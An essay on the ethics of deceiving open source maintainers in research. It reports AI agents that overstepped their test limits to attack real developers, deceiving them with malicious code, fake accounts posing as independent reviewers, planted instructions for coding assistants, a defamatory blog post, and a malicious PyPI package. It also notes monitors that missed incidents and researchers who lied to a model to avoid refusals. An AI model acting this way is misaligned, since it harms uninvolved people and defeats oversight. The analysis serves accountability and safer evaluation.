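Researchers also owe the reviewers something for their time. Payment is the obvious choice, but some volunteers may find it insulting and some employers may forbid it. Tarreau's remark suggests that researchers could instead compensate the project by doing reviews for it. The notice below, whose names and details are invented, offers both.

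> **Subject: A patch you reviewed on March 4 was part of a study**
>
> Dear Martin,
>
> On March 4 you reviewed a patch to the image loader from "Paul Webb". There is no Paul Webb. My research group wrote the patch and put a security flaw in it on purpose, to find out how often reviewers notice such flaws. You had not agreed to this. I am sorry that we lied to you and used your time.
>
> We did not ask you first because a warning would have changed how you read the patch. Helen Marsh, your release coordinator, agreed to the study, and our university's ethics board allowed us to run it without your consent. On February 20 we published a hash of our plan. The plan is attached, so you can check that it matches.
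>
> **The flaw.** The patch frees a block of memory that the program uses again 40 lines later. You approved it, as did seven of the other 11 reviewers. Helen stopped it before anyone applied it. We have checked the project's repository and the four distributions that package it, and found no copy. A tested fix for the original bug is attached.
>
> **Your data.** We have your reply, the time you sent it and a note that you approved the patch. We will publish only totals. Your reply is also in the public archive, which we cannot change, so someone may still connect you with the study.
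>
> **What you can ask for.** Until May 15 you can tell us to delete your data, and you need not give a reason. We will not tell Helen or anyone else on the project. We will pay you $100 for your time or spend two hours reviewing patches for the project, whichever you prefer. You can also decline both. We will send you the results before we publish them.
>
> **What happens next.** On April 7 we will post all 12 patches to the mailing list, with their message IDs, the false names we used and the correct fixes. We will also reply in each original thread to warn that the patch is unsafe. Our post will not name reviewers or say who missed a flaw. If you are worried about it, please write to me before then.
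>
> You can call me on the number below. If you would rather complain to someone outside my group, the ethics board's address is there too.
>
> Professor Ruth Calder

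## What happened when an AI agent under test deceived real developers?

Researchers who plan a deception know whom they have to debrief, but in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had to work this out from its records. An AI agent in one of its evaluations had tried to trick open source developers into accepting malicious code. Nobody at AISI had told the agent to contact the developers, who had nothing to do with the test.

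### The runs of July 25–28

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practicing attacks. In each run, an agent had to break into the range and retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag". Seven models made 122 runs in total. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

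Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, writes that in the most serious run, the agent failed to get the flag by permitted means, then noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub. It looked for a repository from which that machine might download software, and mistakenly chose one whose developers had no link to the test. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* explains that a developer's email address used a domain that the agent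 had already seen in the test network's records.

The project was myNetwork, a network-scanning program. Using the username miraholt31, the agent opened a pull request containing malicious code. It also emailed two developers, attaching malicious downloads to some of the messages, and planted instructions meant for a developer's AI coding assistant in a second project. A successful attack on myNetwork would not have helped the agent with its task, because the project was not connected to the range.

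### Demir's warning

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, found miraholt31's pull request to myNetwork and warned on the project's page that it contained hidden malware. He was not a maintainer of the project. He told Reuters that he had been rejected from more than 20 internships, so he was looking for projects to help on GitHub, where some employers check a candidate's activity.

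The agent denied this. It altered the code, and at one point claimed that the harmful part was left over from private testing. Then a second account, also created by the agent, posted as Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, and said she had reviewed the change and found it clean. The agent planned to post this second opinion a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that it would look independent, according to a summary of its reasoning in a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026). Afterwards miraholt31 thanked "Brandt" for the "independent verification".

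Demir said the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to help check it, and concluded that he had been right. The creator of myNetwork agreed and closed the pull request "for security reasons". It is unknown whether the creator would have refused it without Demir's warning.

Demir thought he had caught a human hacker until AISI told him that he had been arguing with an AI agent. He had assumed it was a person "because it was clearly lying to me", and had not thought an AI could lie to real developers. He told Reuters that the experience had made him more sympathetic to calls for AI companies to be cautious.

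AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and GitHub suspended the fake accounts. AISI seems to count only damage to systems or data as harm. Demir still lost time, and two strangers contradicted him in public on the site he was using to impress employers. The agent also briefly had access to the isolated environment in which a suspicious user, presumably Demir, tested the code. The isolation worked, but a less careful volunteer might have run the code on an ordinary computer. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

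### What could an ethics review have caught?

An ordinary ethics board might never have seen this evaluation. AISI wanted information about models, not people, so the evaluation had no human subjects under the Common Rule's definition. A British committee that asked about human participants would have found none either. The Minnesota board's finding of no human subjects, which was probably wrong for the kernel study, would have been right here. AISI does not mention an ethics review in its public account of the causes.

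A more useful question, from *The Menlo Report*, would have been whether the work could harm people who are not its subjects. A reviewer who asked it while reading the evaluation plan could have found most of the problems beforehand.

| Feature of the evaluation | AISI's explanation | Could a reviewer have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet access | Agents needed to download tools, and a real attacker would have access | Yes, by asking whom the agents could reach |
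| Developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off | The test was meant to measure maximum capability | Yes, though the test needed this |
| No instruction against deceiving people | It had not been clear that trained models needed one | Yes, by reading the agents' instructions |
| No monitoring designed to watch the runs live | General security monitoring was in place | Yes, by asking who could stop an agent, and how soon |
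| Wrong instructions in a number of runs | An error | Probably not, though a trial run might have revealed it |

Switching off the filters is the easiest of these choices to defend. An evaluator learns little about how dangerous a misused model could be if a filter blocks every attack. But removing the filters makes the other safeguards more important, and AISI had left the agents free to contact anyone on the internet.

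OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents' instructions identified the networks they could attack and named several systems that were out of bounds. The instructions did not cover how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, AISI also gave agents working on the harder range the instructions for the easier one. These wrongly ruled out the intended route to the flag, which, according to Anthropic, made the task very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules. Correct instructions might not have prevented the incident, because AISI found that some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed.

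AISI had considered the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. An ethics board that had approved the evaluation in 2025 might also have made this mistake. Human-subjects review normally assumes that a procedure stays about as risky after approval unless the researchers change it, but testing a newer model could make this evaluation more dangerous even if the procedure stayed the same.

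### Would telling the agent to leave people alone have worked?

A reviewer who noticed the missing instruction would probably have asked AISI to add it. AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They went back to the point in the worst run just before the agent submitted the malicious change.

Agents on long tasks work partly from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked the model whether attacking the maintainer was in scope and would harm a real person.

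After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 described an attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not. Its behavior didn't change, though, and it continued the attack in every sample even with 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section that explicitly prohibited attacking, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

An explicit rule therefore made a large difference, and AISI should have included one. The real effect might be larger, since evaluators would normally put such a rule in the task instructions rather than in a summary. But even one failure in 25 is too many if each failure reaches a stranger. An evaluation that relies on the agent following a rule is about as fragile as the kernel researchers' safeguard, and a reviewer should ask what happens when the agent breaks it.

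Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

### Notification and outside review

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within about an hour, they stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI briefed authorities including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) the same day. AISI contacted OpenAI on August 3 and published its account on August 4.

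Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, which confirmed that some of the agent's actions had broken its terms of service. They removed what the agent had left on the site and notified the users it had dealt with. SC Media lists Demir and myNetwork's developer among the people contacted. Going through GitHub made sense because the developers had just received a series of deceptive messages from strangers and had good reason to distrust an email from another stranger.

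AISI withheld the names of the project and the people, which let Demir decide whether to speak publicly. Removing the agent's posts protected anyone who might have copied the code, but also took evidence out of public view. Reuters corroborated Demir's account with archived messages and emails from the time.

As a debriefing, this was fast and fairly complete. AISI may have apologized to the developers in private, but its public post contains no apology and mentions no compensation. The records also contain the developers' own words. Järviniemi and colleagues write that a small number of researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the full transcripts, and a larger group could read versions with sensitive information removed. That limits exposure, but people caught up in a test by accident should have at least as much say over their data as people whom researchers deceived on purpose.

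AISI also announced in August that it intended to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents, carry out an independent review, though the scope was still under discussion. In their later investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that AISI was giving METR the transcripts and relevant access. No findings appear to have been published by early December 2026.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models and analyze their training data. METR had by then documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Independent investigators could explain why Mythos 5 behaved as it did, but they would not necessarily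 consider, as an ethics committee would, whether AISI should have exposed the developers to the model.

### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On October 1, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the three changes it promised in August and could resume most of its evaluation work. It had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. NCSC had supported the work.

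In August, AISI said that its staff would have to justify internet access rather than grant it by default. It also promised to check that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. On October 23, AISI (2026) added that test environments must prevent models from causing harm, whether or not the models behave as expected.

That last principle addresses the weakness the follow-up experiments exposed, because blocking a connection works however the model reasons about its target. The changes treat the incident mainly as a security failure. They would have protected Demir, which would probably matter more to him than which committee had asked for them. But a security team first has to see protecting outsiders as part of its job. AISI's isolation in July had protected its own systems well, and the agents never tried to break out of it.

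### How the case compares with the kernel study

The two cases look much alike to the maintainers. A stranger offers an improvement with a hidden flaw and answers questions about it dishonestly. But the people responsible for the two tests made very different decisions.

| | Kernel study, 2020 | AISI evaluation, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Researchers planned to deceive maintainers | AISI planned no contact with outsiders |
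| Foreseeability | Certain, because deception was the method | Disputed |
| Consent | None, because the researchers chose not to ask | None, because AISI did not expect to involve anyone |
| Containment | A promise to stop approved patches by email | Isolation of AISI's own systems, with an open route to everyone else's |
| Disclosure | Patches identified eight months later, under pressure | People notified and an account published within about a week of discovery |

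Intent counts in AISI's favor, since it had no need to involve the developers. The agent's own intent is harder to describe. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real", although the agent seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often gave bad reasons for such conclusions. For example, it inferred that a maintainer was an AI because the repository contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants.

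AISI said it had not anticipated that agents would use the internet to act against real people. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and disabled filters. His view is more convincing, even though he had the benefit of hindsight. AISI had told the agents to act as security experts and had given them the conditions of a real attacker. Real attackers deceive people, and the xz backdoor had already shown what an attacker could achieve by patiently deceiving a maintainer. Although AISI could not have been expected to predict "Lena Brandt", it should have predicted that an agent in difficulty might attack something outside the range.

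Wu and Lu could have asked for consent in advance, but AISI could not, because nobody knew the agent would choose myNetwork and nobody can get permission from everyone on GitHub. The only way to respect people who have not agreed to such a test is to keep the agent from reaching them.

AISI did much better on disclosure. It found the problem itself and told the people affected without waiting for anyone to expose it. It published quickly, and said that its analysis was unfinished and that it could not be certain what the agent had understood.

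### Good science, or a test nobody should have run?

Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, defended the experiment in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* as "good science and reasonable practice." He said AISI was right to disclose the incident, but that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

There is a serious case for this view. Before companies release an agent to the public, a government should want to know whether it would deceive strangers to finish a task. Simulations are an imperfect way to find out, because models can recognize them. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the incident because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

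But AISI discovered the deception by accident. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools while it measured their hacking ability. A connection restricted to approved download sites might have served that purpose almost as well. Järviniemi and colleagues later built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model working on a security challenge could attack outsiders. They saw the same behavior in other models without involving a real developer, though they already knew what to look for.

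Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the NCSC, was more critical. He compared AISI's incident with others at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, noting that the agents had reached the outside world by different routes and that only AISI had given them internet access on purpose. He told Scientific American that the common failure was the lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring."

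Hobbhahn and Martin agree about what went wrong and differ mostly in how harshly they judge it. Martin's standard seems right for a test with dangerous tools, but it is incomplete, because a monitor that only raises an alarm may do so after the agent has sent its first email. The monitor has to be able to block an action, and to judge it without relying too heavily on the agent's explanation, for a reason Anthropic discovered when it reviewed its own incidents.

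Simon Blanchette, a lecturer in McGill University's management faculty, raised the objection closest to research ethics. McGill University's *OpenAI safety test exposes gaps in AI governance* (2026) summarizes his argument that safety evaluations can transfer risk to third parties who never consented to take part. He was writing about a different test, in which OpenAI's models escaped a controlled environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He called for independent oversight, arguing that companies should not be the only ones to design the tests, judge the failures and decide the consequences.

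His point about consent applies even more strongly to AISI, because OpenAI's models had to find a way out, whereas AISI had left the way open. Martin's remedy would not resolve the consent problem, since a well-monitored test can still put strangers at risk without asking them. Blanchette's remedy fits AISI less well. AISI is itself the kind of outside body that people propose for overseeing companies, so someone independent of AISI would have to review its tests.

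Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objected to saying that the agents had "gone rogue", because the phrase hides the human decisions behind the incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. Her objection is useful in working out what the developers are owed, since only people can apologize to them or change the next test. But her account slightly oversimplifies what the agent did, because AISI had asked it to hack a simulated network and it chose to lie to a student in Texas.

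### A package that strangers did install

A case that Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026, had worse consequences. Mythos 5 was again trying to capture a flag, in an evaluation that an outside partner had built for Anthropic. It was told in the instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a configuration error.

In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a real security vendor's database. Unlike Tschacher's code in 2016, the package did not warn the systems' owners.

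Anthropic searched its records for similar cases and eventually found four incidents, three of which involved other models. In one, a model attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected. It has also signed an agreement with METR, separate from AISI's, for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks.

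An ethics reviewer reading the PyPI plan would have seen an evaluation without internet access and probably found nothing to object to. Reviewing a plan can't reveal an unintended connection, so someone has to test the isolation itself. Monitoring might also have failed. Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and these monitors missed this incident because the model had argued persuasively that everything around it was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior.

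Anthropic also corrected its first account. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the model appeared to believe it was in a simulation. It later concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It also said it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's statements. People notified in July therefore got a milder explanation than the one Anthropic now gives. Evaluators who debrief people early should be ready to write to them again if their account changes.

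### Who is legally responsible?

There has been little debate so far about liability. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, covered AISI's incident without discussing who might be liable. Martin thought that clearer civil liability and better monitoring might deal with failures in testing, but he was wary of rushing to legislate after each incident. He thought the larger question was who is responsible when businesses release agents for general use. Because humans create the agents and give them their tasks, he said, "people have to take responsibility for that".

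Existing law was written with human deceivers in mind. US wire fraud requires an intent to defraud, which nobody at AISI had. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime only if the person responsible knows it is unauthorized, although a more serious offense in the act also covers some reckless conduct. Prosecutors would struggle to show that AISI's staff knew about access that an agent chose to seek while they were not watching.

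A civil claim for negligence seems more fitting. It would depend on whether a careful evaluator should have foreseen the harm, and on whether anyone suffered a loss that the law recognizes. Demir lost some time and, for a while, some confidence in his own judgment, but a claim for those losses would probably fail. The owners of the systems that installed the PyPI package, or the vendor whose database the model entered, might have a stronger claim.

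They would then have to decide whom to sue. Anthropic supplied the model in both cases, but AISI configured its own evaluation, and another company built the faulty test in the PyPI case. OpenAI said in August that it would review its terms for outside testing, including how it agrees on scope and handles requests for internet access. Such agreements can settle whether the AI developer or the tester pays, but they would not normally give an outsider like Demir any rights.

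AISI said in July 2026 that it had never before seen an agent deceive a real person in this way. Now that this is public, evaluators who give a similar agent open internet access will find it harder to claim that they could not have foreseen such deception.

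## What rules should apply when AI agents are sent to real projects on purpose?

AISI never intended its agent to interact with anyone outside the test. In other cases, somebody deliberately had an AI system interact with people who did not know it was an AI. The best-documented case took place on a debating forum rather than a code-hosting site, but like Wu and Lu, the researchers said that telling people about the study would have ruined it.

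### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. When a reply changes their mind, they award its author a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI models to comment on 1,061 posts there, through accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary people.

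The researchers described their method in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. In the first, the models received only the post. In the second, they also received a guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from their last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The system wrote 16 candidate replies, had a model choose between them in a knockout tournament, and posted the winner after a delay of at least ten minutes. The researchers said that one of them had checked every comment for harmful content.

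| Source of the reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with personal details | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI with the post only | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on winning comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. They based this on 478 posts, after excluding the more than half that were later deleted. Profiling people was the most intrusive part of the design, yet it made no clear difference to the result.

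In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed some of the identities the AI had assumed, including a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The false identities also weaken the finding. A story of personal suffering persuades partly because the reader thinks it happened, and none of the three treatments separated the effect of a good argument from the effect of a convincing lie.

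The researchers also misled the AI. In instructions quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, they told the profiling model that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". They presumably wanted to keep the model from refusing. An operator who lies to a model may get around whatever caution its developer built into it.

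### What the ethics committee had asked for

The researchers wrote that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. But the university told 404 Media that the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The recommendations were not legally binding.

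The researchers admitted to the moderators that they had broken the forum's rule against AI comments, and they did not tell participants about the experiment while it was running. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched from the values-based arguments the committee had approved to personalized ones without consulting it again.

The Minnesota board saw the kernel study too late and decided that it had no authority over the research. But early review helps little if researchers can ignore it. The Zurich committee identified much of the problem with the Reddit study beforehand, but could only advise.

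In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, described the checks she would have made. Her conditions for going ahead without consent were close to those for a US waiver, but the study also had to be likely to yield enough knowledge to justify the secrecy, and participants had to be able to withdraw their data afterwards. She would also have required the moderators' permission, as a researcher asks a school's administration before studying its pupils.

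Hurst thought that posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, but admitted that she might not have predicted it. Unlike with a questionnaire, a committee can't read in advance what a model will write to a thousand strangers over four months.

### The moderators' complaint

The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025, when the researchers disclosed it to them. They complained to the university and asked it to advise against publication, apologize publicly, review how it had approved the study, and require moderators' permission for such work in future. The university said it had formally warned the lead researcher and would coordinate with communities before later experiments. But it would not oppose publication, because it considered the insights important and the risks minimal.

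On April 26 the moderators told the forum about the study. Within days, Reddit's chief lawyer announced that the company was preparing "formal legal demands", and the researchers decided not to publish, although their draft was already circulating.

The moderators argued that the study had shown nothing new, and that OpenAI had recently tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum without experimenting on anyone. Testing on a copy is safer, but it can't show whether the person who holds an opinion would give it up, so the researchers were right that a live test could add something.

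The researchers' reason for not asking the moderators is much weaker. The moderators said they would have refused, but a likely refusal doesn't make asking impracticable. One moderator told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025) that they gladly help researchers, especially those who approach them first, and pointed to a list of earlier studies. The moderators objected to secrecy and to the manipulation of members.

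Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, thought the experiment had harmed the forum itself. She asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots. Code review has a similar weakness, since a maintainer who suspects a newcomer is a machine has less reason to teach them.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network that defends researchers' freedom to study technology, called the experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025). It was partly concerned for other researchers, because companies use such scandals to justify restricting studies of their platforms. It urged ethics boards, journals and peer reviewers to be especially vigilant about generative AI. It also asked regulators and industry to support transparency about experiments on the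 public, whether run by scientists, companies or "some random person with a large language model".

### An agent attacks a maintainer

In February 2026, a person of that last kind caused trouble for matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. An agent called MJ Rathbun opened a pull request offering a small performance improvement. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets anyone run an autonomous agent on their own computer. Matplotlib requires a human who can show that they understand any new code, so Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. In his blog post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he writes that he considered this routine.

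The agent responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. It had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and looked for personal information about him online. It also presented invented details as fact. It then posted a link to the attack in the pull request discussion. It later apologized and kept sending code to other projects.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh published much of the operator's explanation. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and the operator had "kind of framed this internally as a kind of social experiment". When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont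 ask me".

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. After hearing of the negative reaction, the operator told the agent only to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared. Its configuration file included a description of it as a "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to back down when it was right.

Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had pretended to be an AI. The agent's posts came too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand, and they fell within 59 hours of continuous activity. But there are no logs beyond its actions on GitHub, and an anonymous operator has an obvious interest in playing down their part.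 Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a comment on Shambaugh's post, thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but pointed out that an operator could also easily prompt it to.

The operator is responsible for supervising the agent, even if they never imagined the attack, because they chose to send it to strangers and told it to handle the replies on its own.

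### 103 pull requests from one account

The same month, an account under the name Kai Gritun opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories without disclosing on GitHub that it was an AI. Each repository received barely more than one on average, so each maintainer would have seen what looked like an ordinary newcomer's first contribution and could not have seen the pattern from their own project alone.

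If each request took half an hour to review, the account would have used about 52 hours of maintainers' time. Some of its patches may have been worth that. But maintainers often spend more time on a newcomer's patch than the code deserves, because they hope the person will stay. The developers of LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, write that for this reason projects would often review anything sent to them. An undisclosed agent gets this extra time even though it won't become a long-term contributor.

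### When does this count as research?

The Zurich study was research on people, since it measured whether they changed their minds. Calling something a "social experiment" doesn't make it research, and the Rathbun operator described no systematic question or plan for analyzing the results. The operator apparently wanted to see what would happen. The Common Rule would not normally apply to a private individual doing this, and no ethics board would have to review it.

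Suppose a US professor ran the same agent, recorded which patches maintainers accepted, and planned to publish the acceptance rate. That would be a systematic investigation. Automated tests can check the agent's code without involving maintainers, but an acceptance rate counts maintainers' decisions, so the professor would be studying them along with the agent. If the professor also compared patches disclosed as AI-written with undisclosed ones, the study would clearly concern how people react to AI, and an IRB should treat it as human subjects research.

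A company, or a project interested only in how agents behave, might not need IRB approval for the same study. In December 2025, agents in AI Village, a public project that gives AI models open-ended goals, sent unsolicited "acts of kindness" to prominent open source figures, which Willison considered spam. The project was demonstrating what the agents would do, and the recipients were incidental to that.

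The professor must therefore ask a board, but the hobbyist, who probably has the least supervision, doesn't have to ask anyone. Their agents create the same work for maintainers, and a project's own rules can cover both.

### What projects and platforms now require

Many open source projects have recently written rules on AI. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub and found AI policies in 245 of them, about 12%. They added policies from 36 well-known projects and organizations and classified all 281.

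| Rule on AI in contributions | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages it for code | 83.3% |
| Forbids it for code | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Requires contributors to disclose it | 48.8% |
| States that disclosure is not required | 4.6% |
| Holds the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), a smaller May study by the same team, found that 78% of 118 policies allowed AI-assisted contributions and 51% required disclosure. Projects seem willing to accept AI-assisted work, but they usually want it to go through a person before it reaches a maintainer. The rules are also still changing. About half of the 92 separate AI policy files the team tracked had already been revised.

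LLVM lets contributors use any tool, but "there must be a human in the loop" who has read everything before asking others to review it. Contributors must label any contribution that contains a substantial amount of AI-generated content and be able to answer questions about it. The policy "bans agents that take action in our digital spaces without human approval". It also forbids using AI on "good first issues", small tasks the project reserves for newcomers to learn from. Rathbun's matplotlib patch was for a "good first issue".

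The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* is similarly strict. It forbids AI agents to sign off on patches, since only a human can legally certify a contribution, and makes the person who submits a patch fully responsible for it. An assistant that finds a bug must prepare a tested fix, leave the result to a human, and "never send anything itself". Kernel developers agreed on the basic approach at a meeting in late 2025. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a policy, promised to write one but did not commit to enforcing it.

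Disclosure has been harder to settle. The kernel developers at first asked contributors to name the AI model in an "Assisted-by" tag. In July 2026, Brauner (2026) proposed a plain "Assisted-by: LLM" in *coding-assistants*, complaining that the names gave companies free advertising and maintainers little useful information. According to the email that carried the proposal, at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches. One online copy of the Linux kernel rules asks for the shorter tag, but the copy on the kernel's documentation site doesn't mention an "Assisted-by" tag, so contributors may find different instructions. Other projects forbid a similar tag that some coding agents add automatically. A researcher who sends an agent to 95 repositories can't rely on one form of disclosure to satisfy them all.

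Reddit bans misleading impersonation and expects users to obey each forum's rules, so the Zurich researchers broke both rules. GitHub has long allowed accounts operated by programs, as long as a human sets up each account and takes responsibility for it, but this doesn't guarantee that maintainers will know a contributor is a machine. GitHub is better placed than any project to notice an account like Kai Gritun's. Some projects limit how many pull requests a contributor may have, but a limit of two would hardly have affected an account that rarely sent more than one.

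### Is disclosure enough?

Disclosure helps mostly by letting maintainers refuse requests quickly. If all 95 projects had banned autonomous agents and the Kai Gritun account had identified itself, maintainers could have closed its requests in perhaps two minutes each, or about three and a half hours in total instead of 52. This works only where a project has already decided whether to allow agents, and Hora and colleagues found no policy in most of the popular repositories they searched.

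Maintainers who welcome AI patches still have to review them, and labeling a patch as AI-generated doesn't reduce the amount of code to review or ensure that anyone can explain it. Christopher Robinson told Axios that many people who now submit security reports lack the knowledge to answer maintainers' questions about them. Some AI contributions are clearly worth reviewing, such as the three security flaws that the company Aisle found this year in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. But maintainers can't identify those contributions without spending time on them.

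LLVM judges a contribution by whether it is worth more to the project than the time needed to review it, and calls one that fails this test an "extractive contribution". The test is useful for research too, because a lab that sends a hundred honestly labeled patches for trivial problems is still taking maintainers' time for its own purposes.

Researchers also have to disclose both the use of AI and the study itself. A maintainer who sees a label such as "Assisted-by: LLM" knows that a model helped with the code, but not that somebody is recording their answer for a paper or whom to contact if the agent misbehaves.

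### Testing whether maintainers accept an agent's patches

Suppose a lab wants to measure how often maintainers accept its agent's patches. The agent tries to fix real bugs, which makes this an easier case than the kernel study. In this invented example, the lab plans to send 72 patches to 12 projects, and two people will each spend half an hour on every patch, for a total of 72 hours.

In a fully disclosed study, the lab first asks each project whether it wants the patches. LLVM already considers exceptions to its ban case by case, and has granted one to a bot that maintains build files. The lab then identifies the agent, the study and a responsible person at the lab in every pull request, and tells reviewers that they may ignore the pull request without giving a reason.

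In the second design, the leaders of the 12 projects agree to the study, but the reviewers see what appears to be a human newcomer and learn the truth only when the study ends. An IRB would have to waive the requirement for the reviewers' consent. If a project requires contributors to disclose AI use, its leader would be exempting the lab from a rule that everyone else must follow.

For a simulation, the lab recruits and pays 36 maintainers, who each review four patches in private copies of the projects.

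| | Full disclosure | Leaders' permission, delayed debriefing | Simulated project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Reviewers can decline before reading | Leaders agree, and reviewers find out later | Every reviewer agrees beforehand |
| Realism | Normal workload, but reviewers know that an agent is involved | Normal workload, and reviewers think they are dealing with a person | Real code, but an artificial workload |
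| Reviewers' time | Up to 72 hours, given knowingly | 72 hours, given without knowing about the study | 72 hours, paid |
| If the agent departs from its instructions | Reviewers know what it is and whom to call | Reviewers blame a person who does not exist | The effects stay in the copy, if the lab has isolated it |

Reviewing the patches takes about as long in each design, so the main difference is whether the reviewers chose to spend that time. In the first two designs, the projects also keep any good fixes. After the simulation, the lab should offer the best patches to the real projects.

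Whether the covert design is the most realistic depends on what the lab wants to know. If the lab plans to release an agent that identifies itself, it needs to know how maintainers treat such an agent, and full disclosure measures this directly. The lab does have to count patches that maintainers close unread separately from those they reject after review. If maintainers close 18 of the 72 patches unread and accept 36 of the other 54, the acceptance rate is 50% overall but 67% among the patches they reviewed. The overall rate reflects attitudes to agents as well as the quality of the code. The rate among reviewed patches is closer to a judgment of the code, although the maintainers who chose to review them may have been friendlier than most.

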